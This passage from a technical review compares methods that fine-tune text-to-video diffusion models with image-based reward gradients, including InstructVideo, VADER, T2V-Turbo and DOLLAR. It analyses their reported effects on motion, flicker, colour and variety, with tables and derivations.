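Here $F=16$ is the number of frames, $S=4$ the number of segments, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weights fall off; it is unrelated to the gradient vector above. Frames are numbered from 0, so the centre is frame 8. Suppose that a training step draws frames 2, 6, 9 and 13. Their weights for the three values of $\lambda$ that the paper discusses are:

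| Frame | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ (default) | $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.000006 |
| 6 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.018 |
| 9 | 0.607 | 0.368 | 0.135 |
| 13 | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Share of frames 6 and 9 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

At the default setting, two of the four frames account for 98% of the reward. Averaged over all possible draws, frame 8 alone receives 46% of the weight, and frames 7, 8 and 9 together receive 80%. InstructVideo therefore handles uneven frames largely by rewarding fewer of them, which makes it more similar than it first appears to later recipes that score only the first or only the last frame.

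The weights also change the strength of the reward, because the formula divides by $S$ instead of the sum of the weights. Four equally weighted frames have a total weight of 4, while the centre-weighted version averages about 0.54, roughly a seventh of that. The total also varies, from about 1.39 when the draw includes frames 7 and 8 to as little as 0.07 when it includes frames 4 and 11. An Adam-type optimiser would mostly cancel a constant factor of seven, but it cannot cancel a twentyfold difference between draws, so most of the learning comes from steps that happen to draw frames next to the centre.

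This makes the test of $\lambda$ hard to interpret. With $\lambda=2$ the reward signal was too weak. With $\lambda=0.5$ training became unstable, and the HPSv2 score fell steeply. The score later rose again, but its variance also rose, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign of worse videos. In the example above, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5 still leaves 88% of the weight on the two central frames but doubles the total weight. Too strong a reward might therefore explain the instability just as well as too many rewarded frames. The paper's warning against reward signals that are "overly dense or excessively strong" allows both explanations.

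The only direct test of the two remedies is the single clip of a dog in a park. Removing either remedy visibly degrades the clip's motion, but Yuan and colleagues do not quantify the difference, so the test is a poor basis for choosing between the remedies.

### Scores and raters

The team did report HPSv2 scores, measured on the first frame of each segment, for prompts about the 45 species used in training, six new species and subjects other than animals. The comparison includes three other tuning methods. DDPO is the reinforcement-learning method of Black and colleagues. Reward-weighted regression trains the model on generated samples and gives high-scoring ones more weight. DRaFT, as Clark and colleagues described it, starts sampling from pure noise and backpropagates through only the last step.

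| Method | Trained species | New species | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 20 sampling steps | 0.2506 | 0.2502 | 0.2557 |
| Base model, 50 sampling steps | 0.2542 | 0.2541 | 0.2610 |
| DDPO | 0.2511 | 0.2524 | 0.2564 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 0.2550 | 0.2517 | 0.2625 |
| DRaFT | 0.2584 | 0.2561 | 0.2644 |
| InstructVideo | 0.2717 | 0.2645 | 0.2682 |

InstructVideo leads in every column, but its lead over DRaFT shrinks from 0.013 on the trained species to 0.004 on other subjects. The second gap is small compared with the reported spread around each mean, which is between 0.010 and 0.020. DDPO gained less than the base model gains from using 50 sampling steps. DDPO and reward-weighted regression stopped improving after about 11 hours of training, and the backpropagation methods, which had been behind, then overtook them.

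This comparison provides limited evidence about video for two reasons. HPSv2 is both the reward and the evaluation metric, so the table shows how well each method optimises HPSv2. The team also gave all the tuned models segment sampling and centre weights to hold the reward constant, so the differences between them reflect the optimisation method and don't isolate the effect of these two remedies.

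The human evaluation is more favourable but small. Two people with research experience in generative models compared pairs of clips for 100 prompts. On quality, they preferred InstructVideo to the base model in 75.5% of judgements, with 15.5% ties and 9.0% for the base model. Against DRaFT, they preferred InstructVideo in 76.0%, with 10.5% ties and 13.5% for DRaFT. Most judgements on fit with the prompt were ties. A single judgement of quality covered general appearance, aesthetic appeal and the smoothness of structure and colour over time, so a clip with richer fur and slightly worse motion could easily win.

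The team also repeated the procedure with ImageReward and saw similar gains in structure, colour and detail, though in a different style. Lower-quality training clips led to lower final scores, but the tuned model still scored well above the clips it started from.

### VADER

Prabhudesai and colleagues published VADER in July 2024. It samples from pure noise, so it needs prompts but no videos, which they count as an advantage over InstructVideo. The algorithm has a general cutoff $K$, but the experiments use $K=1$ and a random subset of equally weighted frames.

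LoRA, half-precision storage of the frozen weights and gradient checkpointing reduce memory use further. A run took 12 hours on average on two 48 GB GPUs, and the code can also run on a single 16 GB GPU. The team applied the method to three text-to-video models (VideoCrafter, Open-Sora 1.2 and ModelScope) and to Stable Video Diffusion, which animates a given image. Besides the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore, the team used an object detector to reward the absence of an object, such as a book.

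The scores for the text-to-video runs changed much more than those of InstructVideo. The training prompts were 50 descriptions of actions from the HPSv2 collection. The test prompts combined animals with riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes.

| Method | Aesthetic, training prompts | Aesthetic, test prompts | HPS, training prompts | HPS, test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
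| DDPO | 4.63 | 4.52 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| DPO | 4.71 | 4.41 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| VADER | 7.31 | 7.12 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) normally trains on pairs of outputs ranked by people, but here the team ranked the pairs with the reward model. VADER converged within 12 GPU-hours, while DPO and DDPO made no real progress. The proposed explanation is that a reward gradient provides a separate signal for every pixel of every scored frame, whereas DDPO and DPO learn from one number per clip. Consistent with this, VADER's lead over DDPO after 100 training steps grew with video resolution.

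The flat scores show that DDPO is slow on video, as Yuan and colleagues also found, but they don't show what scores it would eventually reach. Clark and colleagues cite a DDPO run on images that reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. With more training, DDPO might reach the same scores on video and develop the same problems.

VADER's gains carried over almost completely to new prompts. They also carried over for Stable Video Diffusion, where training on photographs of Labradors raised the aesthetic score from 4.96 to 7.64 on photographs of Maltese dogs. This is good generalisation if the higher score means better video, but we would expect the same result if the model had learned one high-scoring look and applied it to everything.

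The team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare the HPS-tuned model with ModelScope. Raters preferred VADER's video quality in 79% of 100 responses and its match to the prompt in 61%. With 100 independent responses, the second figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so it only just excludes an even split. The team did not ask raters about motion.

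VADER also includes rewards that respond to several frames, but its results suggest that a video-level reward may not solve the problem. One of these rewards came from VideoMAE, a network that classifies the action in a clip. Training raised the probability it gave to the prompted action from 0.14 to 0.79. For the prompt "a person eating donuts", the tuned model made the face clearer and the donut more colourful. It also added sprinkles, which helped the classifier distinguish eating donuts from baking cookies, a mistake it had often made with the earlier clips. Most of that reward could have come from a single frame.

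The other was V-JEPA, a network trained to predict hidden parts of a video from the visible parts. Prabhudesai and colleagues used it to make longer clips. They fed the last frame from Stable Video Diffusion back in as the starting image for another clip, three rounds in all, which tripled the length. Errors built up from round to round, and a teddy bear lost its shape. Training on the negative of V-JEPA's prediction error reduced the distortion in the example pictures, which are the only results given for this reward. A still clip is presumably very easy to predict, so anyone training with this reward would want to check that it hasn't reduced the motion.

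### Comparing the two accounts

The two teams disagree about how an image reward affects motion. Yuan and colleagues had to change the reward twice to preserve motion, while Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no collapse and credit pre-training for this.

| | InstructVideo | VADER |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | ModelScopeT2V | VideoCrafter, Open-Sora 1.2, ModelScope, Stable Video Diffusion |
| Image scorers | HPSv2, plus one run with ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor, HPSv2, HPSv2.1, PickScore |
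| Start of sampling in training | Real clip with noise added | Pure noise |
| Denoising steps with a gradient | Last one | Last one |
| Frames rewarded | One from each of four segments, mostly the central ones | Random subset, equal weights |
| HPS score, base to tuned | 0.2506 to 0.2717 | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| Reported damage | Broken motion, twitching, colour jitter before the remedies | None |
| Numerical measure of flicker or motion | None | None for the image rewards |

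The settings overlap more than the conflicting reports suggest. Both teams tuned ModelScope on HPSv2 at least once, using a low-rank adapter and backpropagating through only the last sampling step. Pre-training can't explain the different results in that case, because the base model was the same.

The size of the gains makes the disagreement harder to explain. If the HPS figures are on the same scale, as the similar base scores suggest, VADER raised the reward almost four times as much as InstructVideo did. More optimisation should bring more damage, yet VADER reports none. This may be partly because VADER's random subset of frames was very small. The paper does not give its size, but one or two frames per clip would give a sparser signal than four. The two teams may also have looked for different things. VADER reports no temporal measure for its image rewards, and its published comparisons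 for them are rows of still frames, in which flicker is hard to spot and a loss of movement is even harder.

A model can also lose a good share of its motion without collapsing into identical or incoherent frames. A drop like the one Zhang and colleagues measured with random frames would be easy to miss by eye. Other evidence also suggests that pre-training doesn't always protect a model. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a model tuned on PickScore fell far below its base model early in training, which the paper calls clear reward hacking. A later run with PickScore on the first frame of Wan2.1 is better grouped with the changes in style and content.

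A decisive test would start from one base model, one scorer, and the same prompts and starting noise. It would compare rewarding all frames, a random few, the central two, or one fixed frame, with the weights normalised to keep the reward equally strong. It would also include a run that rewards all frames more weakly, since InstructVideo's centre weights change both which frames count and how strong the reward is. Each of these runs would be done from both pure noise and noised real clips. The test should compare runs at equal reward, not after equal numbers of steps, because a recipe that learns slowly will look safer at any given step. Flicker and the amount of movement would need separate measurements, and raters would need a question about motion alone.

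Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they report the loss of motion without matching figures for flicker or the reward each run reached.

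## Adding the image score to consistency distillation

Truncated backpropagation discards most of the sampler's gradient because the sampler is long. Another line of work shortens the sampler. Consistency distillation trains a student model to jump from any noise level to the clean video in one step. The student can then produce a usable clip in four to eight steps, while the original model, the teacher, needs about fifty. Each training step already produces a clean clip in one jump, so a trainer can decode that clip, score its frames and send the gradient back through a single pass of the network.

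### How consistency distillation works

A trained diffusion model defines a path from every noisy latent down to a clean one. The path solves a differential equation, and DDIM follows it in discrete steps. All points on one path lead to the same clean latent, so a network that maps points to their end point should give the same answer for each of them. A consistency model learns this map from pairs of neighbouring points:

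1. Encode a real captioned clip and add noise up to a random level $t_{n+k}$, which gives the latent $z_{t_{n+k}}$.
2. Run the frozen teacher for one DDIM step down to a lower level $t_n$, which gives $\hat z_{t_n}$.
3. Apply the student $f_\theta$ to the noisier latent, and a slow-moving copy of the student, $f_{\theta^-}$, to the less noisy one.
4. Change $\theta$ to bring the two outputs closer together.

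The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{CD}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[d\big(f_\theta(z_{t_{n+k}},c,t_{n+k}),\;f_{\theta^-}(\hat z_{t_n},c,t_n)\big)\Big]$$

where $d$ is a distance such as squared error and $\theta^-$ is a running average of past values of $\theta$ that receives no gradient.

A student that gave the same output for every input would satisfy this loss perfectly. The student's form rules that out:

$$f_\theta(z,c,t)=c_{\mathrm{skip}}(t)\,z+c_{\mathrm{out}}(t)\,F_\theta(z,c,t)$$

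$F_\theta$ is the neural network. At the lowest noise level, $c_{\mathrm{skip}}=1$ and $c_{\mathrm{out}}=0$, so the student has to return its input, which is already almost clean. This fixes the correct output at that level. The loss then makes the student's outputs match at each pair of neighboring noise levels, which extends the correct output to higher levels until the student can go directly from pure noise to a clean sample.

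The teacher's step also includes classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between the noise estimates with and without the prompt. The student learns to reproduce the guided result, so it needs one network pass per step, while the teacher needs two.

Distilling a video model to run faster can lower its quality. VideoCrafter2, an open text-to-video model, has a total VBench score of 80.44 with its normal sampler, while a plain consistency student distilled from it scores 73.97 with four steps. Imaging quality drops from 67.22 to 52.72. This loss of quality was the reason for adding a reward.

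### Where the reward enters

Computing $L_{\mathrm{CD}}$ requires evaluating $f_\theta(z_{t_{n+k}},c,t_{n+k})$, the student's estimate of the finished latent. Decoding this estimate gives a video, and the reward's gradient passes back through the scorer, the decoder and that one evaluation of the student, so there is no chain of sampling steps to store.

The two methods also apply the reward at different noise levels. Truncated backpropagation, as in InstructVideo, trains the last denoising step, which can change little beyond surface detail. Consistency distillation draws the noise level at random from the whole range, so the reward can directly affect layout and movement, which could improve the motion or damage it.

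Training also differs from use because the reward scores clips made in a single jump, while users see clips made in four or more steps. A single jump from very high noise produces a rough guess.

### T2V-Turbo

In May 2024, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *T2V-Turbo*, combined the distillation loss with two rewards:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{CD}}-\beta_{\mathrm{img}}J_{\mathrm{img}}-\beta_{\mathrm{vid}}J_{\mathrm{vid}}$$

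$J_{\mathrm{img}}$ is the sum of HPSv2.1 scores over six randomly chosen frames of the one-jump clip. Li and colleagues added $J_{\mathrm{vid}}$ to cover motion and transitions. It comes from a video-text model that measures how well the whole clip matches the caption. Because no open model of human video preferences was available, they chose models trained for general matching of video and text.

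They trained two students for 10,000 steps on WebVid10M, with one 16-frame clip per GPU and up to eight A100s. They updated only a low-rank adapter in each student.

| | VideoCrafter2 student | ModelScope student |
|---|---|---|
| Clip size | 512 × 320 at 16 frames per second | 256 × 256 at 8 frames per second |
| Video-text model | InternVideo2 (second stage) | ViCLIP |
| $\beta_{\mathrm{img}}$ | 1 | 2 |
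| $\beta_{\mathrm{vid}}$ | 2 | 3 |

$J_{\mathrm{img}}$ is a sum over six frames, so if the code follows the printed formula, a $\beta_{\mathrm{img}}$ of 1 gives the mean score a weight of 6, and a $\beta_{\mathrm{img}}$ of 2 gives it a weight of 12. The ModelScope student therefore trained under the stronger per-frame reward.

The human evaluation used 700 prompts from EvalCrafter, a video benchmark based on real user requests. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared pairs of clips, and the figures are the percentage of comparisons that T2V-Turbo won.

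| T2V-Turbo against | Visual quality | Fit with prompt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VideoCrafter2 as teacher** | | | |
| Student without rewards (4 steps each) | 73.1 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| Teacher at 50 steps (student at 4) | 53.0 | 52.6 | 54.1 |
| Teacher at 50 steps (student at 8) | 61.0 | 59.6 | 62.0 |
| **ModelScope as teacher** | | | |
| Student without rewards (4 steps each) | 77.1 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
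| Teacher at 50 steps (student at 4) | 66.9 | 60.4 | 61.7 |
| Teacher at 50 steps (student at 8) | 68.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |

Raters clearly preferred the students trained with the rewards to those trained without them. The four-step student's 53.0% win over VideoCrafter2 is narrower, and would be within the margin of error of an even split if each prompt received one judgement. Raters were not asked about motion, and they compared only the version with both rewards, so the human study does not show what the per-frame reward does alone.

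### What each reward did alone

The ablation separates the effects of the two rewards. For each teacher, it compares a plain consistency student with students also trained with the video-text reward, the per-frame reward, or both, all sampled in four steps. The VBench colour score measures how often objects have the colour given in the prompt.

| Student | Total | Aesthetic quality | Subject consistency | Dynamic degree | Temporal flickering | Motion smoothness | Colour |
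|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ModelScope** | | | | | | | |
| No reward | 75.84 | 48.99 | 93.06 | 46.11 | 98.51 | 98.00 | 85.72 |
| Video-text | 77.28 | 51.70 | 93.24 | 55.00 | 98.49 | 97.27 | 86.97 |
| Per-frame | 79.51 | 64.69 | 97.64 | 38.33 | 98.46 | 95.83 | 76.45 |
| Both | 80.62 | 60.04 | 94.82 | 66.39 | 97.99 | 95.64 | 89.67 |
| **VideoCrafter2** | | | | | | | |
| No reward | 73.97 | 54.56 | 94.02 | 42.50 | 99.06 | 98.84 | 79.12 |
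| Video-text | 77.57 | 58.66 | 95.46 | 25.00 | 98.78 | 98.79 | 86.90 |
| Per-frame | 80.42 | 63.08 | 96.52 | 47.50 | 97.50 | 97.29 | 84.12 |
| Both | 81.01 | 63.04 | 96.28 | 49.17 | 97.48 | 97.34 | 89.90 |

The ModelScope student behaved as the per-frame formula predicts. With only HPSv2.1 as reward, its frames became much more attractive and more alike, and fewer clips contained movement. Background consistency, which measures how similar the setting stays across frames, reached 99.59. The colour score fell by nine points, meaning the student more often gave objects a colour the prompt had not requested, even though HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input. Adding the video-text reward reversed the losses in movement and colour accuracy but slightly reduced aesthetic quality.

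For the VideoCrafter2 student, by contrast, the per-frame reward raised the dynamic degree by five points and also raised the colour score. The other two temporal measures each fell by about a point and a half. Those drops look small because the scale is compressed near 100. Converting the scores back into pixel differences shows that the average change between neighbouring frames rose from 0.94% to 2.50% of the full brightness range. The figure for the teacher's clips is 1.59%, so the student was steadier than its teacher without the reward and less steady with it.

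Some of this increase may be a side effect of sharper pictures. A plain consistency student tends to produce soft, smooth frames, and the per-frame reward raised imaging quality from 52.72 to 72.91. The same small shimmer changes more pixel values in a sharply drawn coat of fur than in a blurred one. Telling this effect apart from a real increase in flicker would require looking at the clips. Adding the video-text reward left the flickering and smoothness scores almost exactly where the per-frame reward had put them.

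The video-text reward did not reliably preserve motion either. Used alone, it raised the ModelScope student's dynamic degree from 46.11 to 55.00 but cut the VideoCrafter2 student's from 42.50 to 25.00, the largest loss of motion in the table. A model that matches clips with captions can often recognise the content from a still picture, so a nearly motionless clip may score very well. Like VADER's action classifier, the reward takes several frames as input but does not require much movement between them.

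The teacher may well contribute to these differences, but the two students also had different video-text models, reward weights, resolutions and frame rates. Li and colleagues tried each video-text model with each teacher, which would help to separate these factors, but they report only summary scores for those runs in the main results.

Some of these differences may also be due to chance. The dynamic-degree values in the table all correspond to whole numbers of clips out of 360, which fits five clips for each of 72 prompts. If the clips are independent, the difference between two students has a standard error of nearly four points. The VideoCrafter2 student's gain of 5.0 is then compatible with no change, the ModelScope student's loss of 7.8 is borderline, and the loss of 17.5 under the video-text reward is much larger than chance would explain. The table also gives only one result for each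 setting, so it doesn't show how much two identical training runs would differ.

For both teachers, the dynamic degree with both rewards was about 19 points higher than the sum of their separate effects would give. For the ModelScope student, the per-frame reward alone lowered dynamic degree by 8 points and the video-text reward alone raised it by 9, but together they raised it by 20. Li and colleagues don't propose a mechanism for this.

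The total VBench score rose in all six rewarded runs, including the two that lost motion, largely because VBench gives motion little weight. Dynamic degree, its measure of motion, counts half as much as each of the other six quality dimensions and makes up about 6% of the total score. For the ModelScope student, the per-frame reward added about 1.9 points to the total by improving aesthetic quality and subtracted 0.5 by reducing motion. Even if all its clips had been static, that student would have scored about 77.2, compared with 75.84 without a reward.

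### T2V-Turbo-v2

*T2V-Turbo-v2* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up, kept VideoCrafter2 as the teacher and varied the rewards and the training data. Dropping the slow-moving copy of the student freed enough memory to train all the weights instead of an adapter. The main version combines HPSv2.1, CLIPScore (the plain similarity between an image and its caption) and InternVideo2. HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore each have a weight of 0.2 and apply to two frames per clip, so HPSv2.1 has a much lower weight than in the original T2V-Turbo.

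The new version also adds motion guidance to the teacher's step. The temporal attention maps in a video model show how strongly each frame draws on every other frame, which describes the movement fairly well. During the noisiest half of the steps, the guidance pushes the teacher's map toward that of the real training clip, and the student learns to imitate the result. The guidance is slow to compute, so the new version computes it once for the whole dataset before training.

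With motion guidance, dynamic degree rose from 61.39 to 90.00 and motion smoothness stayed at about 97. Raters compared clips for 50 prompts that called for movement and preferred the guided version's motion in 63.6% of cases, though its overall appeal in only 55.2%. The guided version's total VBench score was 83.52. (The abstract gives 85.13, which is the quality score alone.)

The reward ablation uses motion guidance throughout and trains on a mixture of two datasets:

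| Rewards | Total | Aesthetic quality | Dynamic degree | Temporal flickering | Motion smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.02 | 60.12 | 76.39 | 97.00 | 97.35 |
| HPSv2.1 | 79.07 | 63.61 | 81.39 | 95.22 | 95.01 |
| CLIPScore | 80.65 | 61.86 | 76.94 | 96.49 | 97.87 |
| InternVideo2 | 81.37 | 65.74 | 57.50 | 96.66 | 97.30 |
| HPSv2.1 + CLIPScore | 81.24 | 60.76 | 60.56 | 95.82 | 97.34 |
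| HPSv2.1 + InternVideo2 | 82.02 | 67.67 | 58.61 | 97.33 | 97.03 |
| CLIPScore + InternVideo2 | 82.04 | 62.91 | 66.67 | 97.94 | 98.15 |
| All three | 83.52 | 62.61 | 90.00 | 97.35 | 97.07 |

As in the earlier ablation, HPSv2.1 alone raised dynamic degree by five points and lowered the flickering and smoothness scores by about two. InternVideo2 alone again reduced motion by nearly 19 points, this time despite the guidance. Fairly consistently, then, with the VideoCrafter2 teacher, the image scorer makes clips less steady and the video-text model makes them stiller.

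The bottom row is harder to explain. Removing any one of the three rewards lowers dynamic degree by 23 to 31 points. Li and colleagues take the table as evidence for using a diverse set of rewards, and the total scores support that. But some of a 30-point swing in the motion score between neighbouring settings could easily come from the training run itself, and the table again has only one result per setting.

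HPSv2.1 alone barely changed the total score here (79.02 to 79.07), but in the first T2V-Turbo it raised the VideoCrafter2 student's total by more than six points. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the data. The lower reward weight and the smaller number of rewarded frames could also explain part of the difference.

They tested the effect of the training data separately, using all three rewards and no motion guidance. WebVid-10M has clips of mixed quality and short captions, while VidGen-1M and OpenVid-1M have better pictures and long, detailed captions. When they mixed WebVid with other data, they applied the rewards only to the WebVid clips.

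| Training data | Total, without → with rewards | Dynamic degree | Temporal flickering |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVid | 78.52 → 80.97 | 53.06 → 55.83 | 98.33 → 98.28 |
| VidGen | 77.41 → 80.26 | 78.33 → 93.61 | 97.95 → 95.03 |
| WebVid | 76.15 → 81.34 | 84.72 → 48.89 | 96.58 → 98.13 |
| OpenVid + WebVid | 73.30 → 81.00 | 61.94 → 45.28 | 96.07 → 97.60 |
| VidGen + WebVid | 78.49 → 82.93 | 75.56 → 61.39 | 97.42 → 97.54 |

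The total rose least on the datasets with long captions. Li and colleagues suspect that the captions were too long for the reward models. HPSv2.1 and CLIP take at most 77 tokens (word pieces) and InternVideo2 at most 40, so much of a detailed caption is cut off.

Motion also split by caption length, falling in all three runs where the rewards acted on short captions and rising in both runs where they acted on long ones. In a further test on the VidGen and WebVid mixture, extending the rewards to VidGen's long captions raised dynamic degree from 61.39 to 69.17 and lowered the semantic score, VBench's summary of how well clips match their prompts, from 78.33 to 74.49. Possibly, a reward that can use the whole of a short caption pulls every frame harder toward it, and a clip with less movement satisfies that pull more easily. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

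In these runs, the reward's apparent effect on motion also depends partly on the reward-free student used for comparison. On WebVid, with the same teacher, the rewarded students of the first and second versions had almost the same dynamic degree, 49.17 and 48.89. But the reward-free student scored 42.50 in the first version and 84.72 in the second, so the reward counts as a gain in motion in the first and a heavy loss in the second. The second version trained all the weights and sampled in 16 steps instead of 4, among other changes.

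Li and colleagues also tried giving each loss the data that suited it best, with the distillation loss on VidGen's attractive clips and the rewards on WebVid's short captions. This distorted the colours of the generated videos, which they call reward over-optimisation. Applying the distillation loss to both datasets while keeping the rewards on WebVid avoided the problem, and they conclude that this loss is "an essential regularizer". The distillation loss seems to work only on the kind of prompt it covers, so a trainer should also distil on the prompts used for the rewards.

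### DOLLAR and the latent reward model

Both versions of T2V-Turbo work with 16-frame clips. Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DOLLAR*, distilled a variant of CogVideoX that generates 128 frames, and at that length a backward pass through HPSv2 or PickScore needed more than 90 GB of GPU memory. They replaced the scorer with a small stand-in network $R_\phi$ that reads latents directly. It learns to copy the real scorer $r$ on both real and generated clips:

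$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(r(\mathrm{Dec}(x))-R_\phi(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

The real scorer now only has to output a score, so it doesn't need to be differentiable. The student trains on the gradient of the stand-in $R_\phi$, whose backward pass takes 26 MB. In its text-conditioned form, $R_\phi$ has 763,009 parameters, compared with 632 million for the scorer. $R_\phi$ trains alongside the student. Otherwise, the student could drift toward latents that $R_\phi$ scores incorrectly, which would add a second way to exploit the reward.

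Besides consistency distillation, DOLLAR uses variational score distillation, which tries to make the student's outputs as a whole resemble the teacher's. One network estimates which direction makes a clip more probable under the teacher, $s_{\mathrm{real}}$, and another does the same for the student's own current output, $s_{\mathrm{fake}}$. The student $G_\theta$ then follows the difference:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{VSD}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[(s_{\mathrm{real}}(x)-s_{\mathrm{fake}}(x))\,\nabla_\theta G_\theta\big]$$

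This loss gives sharp clips but tends to make them similar to one another, which the consistency loss counteracts. The complete training loss adds the latent reward with a weight of 1 and the consistency loss with a weight of 0.5.

| | Teacher, 50 steps | DOLLAR with PickScore, 4 steps | DOLLAR with HPSv2, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total VBench score | 80.25 | 82.37 | 82.57 |
| Aesthetic quality | 61.21 | 63.80 | 63.14 |
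| Subject consistency | 83.99 | 93.77 | 92.57 |
| Dynamic degree | 99.44 | 75.83 | 81.67 |
| Temporal flickering | 96.42 | 96.30 | 97.48 |
| Motion smoothness | 98.09 | 97.76 | 98.59 |
| Colour | 77.00 | 77.95 | 74.78 |

Both students move less than the teacher. We can't tell from the table how much of that comes from the reward, because distillation alone may also reduce motion. The two scorers are easier to compare with each other. PickScore gave lower dynamic degree, flickering and smoothness scores than HPSv2, and the team's human raters, who judged motion separately, also rated its motion lower. Ding and colleagues write that PickScore improved visual quality but probably made motion worse, while HPSv2 improved both. The two image scorers thus affected motion differently despite having the same architecture and similar training data, and the per-frame formula can't predict which would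 do more harm.

The clearest sign of reward hacking comes from a run without the consistency loss. On long prompts, adding the PickScore reward to variational score distillation raised the VBench quality score from 80.95 to 84.01 but lowered the semantic score from 76.61 to 72.51. On VBench's original short prompts, some as brief as "a bus", the semantic score fell from 76.67 to 60.04 and the total from 79.94 to 78.12. With the consistency loss, the PickScore student scored 77.90 for semantics on the long prompts, which supports the idea that consistency distillation acts as a regulariser. The short-prompt results also show that adding a reward does not always raise the total VBench score, and that testing only on long prompts can miss much of the damage.

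The reward also made the clips less varied. Ding and colleagues used the Vendi score, where higher means more varied, to measure how much five clips for the same prompt differed. The teacher scored 2.34, variational score distillation alone 1.91, and variational score distillation combined with consistency distillation 2.14. Adding the reward lowered the score to 1.98, reversing most of the gain from the consistency loss.

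Over-optimisation sometimes set in within a few hundred steps. The team suspects that the small batch, one clip per GPU, made it worse. A lower learning rate or reward weight slowed training without solving the problem. In a separate test, they used VBench's dynamic degree, a measure of motion, as the reward. The score climbed to 0.97, against an average of 0.75 in the training data, and the clips filled with meaningless movement that spoiled the pictures, which the team calls a "noise flow". Over-optimising image rewards can instead reduce motion. When Ding and colleagues directly optimised JPEG compressibility, an image reward that favours small file sizes, overall quality also fell.

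### Reward terms in newer few-step generators

Since 2025, much of the work on fast video generators has used distribution matching distillation, which is closely related to the variational score distillation in DOLLAR. The generator that Zhang and colleagues tuned with ImageReward is one example. They started from a few-step version of Wan2.1 that was already distilled, so the loss of motion they measured with random frames was in addition to any effect distillation had already had.

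A different paper with almost the same title, *Reward Forcing* (2025), reports that video models become more and more static during distribution matching distillation, even without an image scorer. A likely reason is that the loss penalises the student for clips the teacher would rarely make, but hardly penalises it for leaving out clips the teacher does make. The student can keep the loss low by staying in the safest part of the teacher's range, and clips with little movement are probably the easiest to get right in a few steps.

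*Reward Forcing* addresses this by using a reward without backpropagating through it. It weights each generated clip by its motion quality, so that clips with better motion count for more in the distillation loss. In effect, it tilts the target distribution toward such clips and fits the student to the tilted target. The direction of each update still comes from the distillation loss, which makes it harder for training to find odd pixel patterns that score well. However, the weights can only favour motion that some generated clips already contain.

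*Joint Alignment and Distillation for Video Generation via Sample-Guided Distribution Matching* (2026) goes further by writing the preference term as another distribution matching loss. It argues against adding a ready-made reinforcement learning objective to a distillation loss. The generator receives the distillation and preference gradients at once, and both use the same model of its current output as their reference.

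Measuring the reward's effect on such a generator requires a control that went through the same distillation without the reward. The DOLLAR table compares against the original many-step model, so a drop in motion could come from either the distillation or the reward.

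## Colour, style and variety as the score rises

After training on HPSv2.1 alone, the ModelScope student in T2V-Turbo gave objects the wrong colour more often than before. Viewers can see this kind of damage in a single frame, usually as oversaturated colour, harsh contrast, glossy skin and fabric, or an unrequested painted or rendered look. Clips also start to resemble one another, which viewers can see only by comparing several.

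### How the look arises

HPSv2 and PickScore were trained on people's choices between the outputs of ordinary image generators. People probably often preferred a vivid picture to a dull one, while few pairs compared a normal picture with a garish one. A scorer trained on these choices can keep scoring more colourful images higher, well beyond the range of its training data. The LAION predictor has a simpler version of the problem because it is linear in the CLIP vector. Its gradient with respect to that vector is the same for a dull image and a vivid one, so it keeps pushing for a more appealing image even when the image is already appealing.

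Averaging the gradient over frames favours changes that all frames share. Suppose each frame's gradient has a shared part of length 1, such as warmer light, and a frame-specific part of length 3, such as a better pose. If the frame-specific parts point in unrelated directions, averaging over 16 frames leaves the shared part at 1 but shrinks the frame-specific part to about $3/\sqrt{16}=0.75$, so the warmer light now has more influence than the better pose. The real reduction is weaker because neighbouring frames resemble each other. But the same averaging happens over the prompts in a batch and over successive training steps, which is probably why a tuned model gives everything it generates the same look.

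Nothing in the reward protects variety either. Some methods add a penalty for moving away from the base model, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $p_0$ is the base model's distribution over clips and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

$$p^*(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p_0(x\mid c)\,e^{R(x,c)/\alpha}$$

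Suppose the base model produces four looks equally often for a prompt, with HPS scores of 0.24, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.28. With a penalty weight of $\alpha=0.05$, the best-scoring look makes up 37% of the clips. This rises to 83% at $\alpha=0.01$ and 100% without a penalty. Gaps of this size are common among the HPSv2 scores that Yuan and colleagues reported.

### Evidence from still images

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared the damage that different kinds of reward do. They tuned Janus-Pro, an open image generator, with reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps, using a different reward in each of four runs. The first used HPS. The second used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. The third used ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an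 image matches its prompt, and the fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

Each reward mostly improved the metrics closest to it. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of correct objects and prompt match, and the run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or on ORM had the opposite effect on these metrics. PickScore showed no consistent rise in any run, including the HPS run, even though the two scorers are similar. Tracking a second scorer that is kept out of training therefore takes little compute and can warn that the reward is being exploited.

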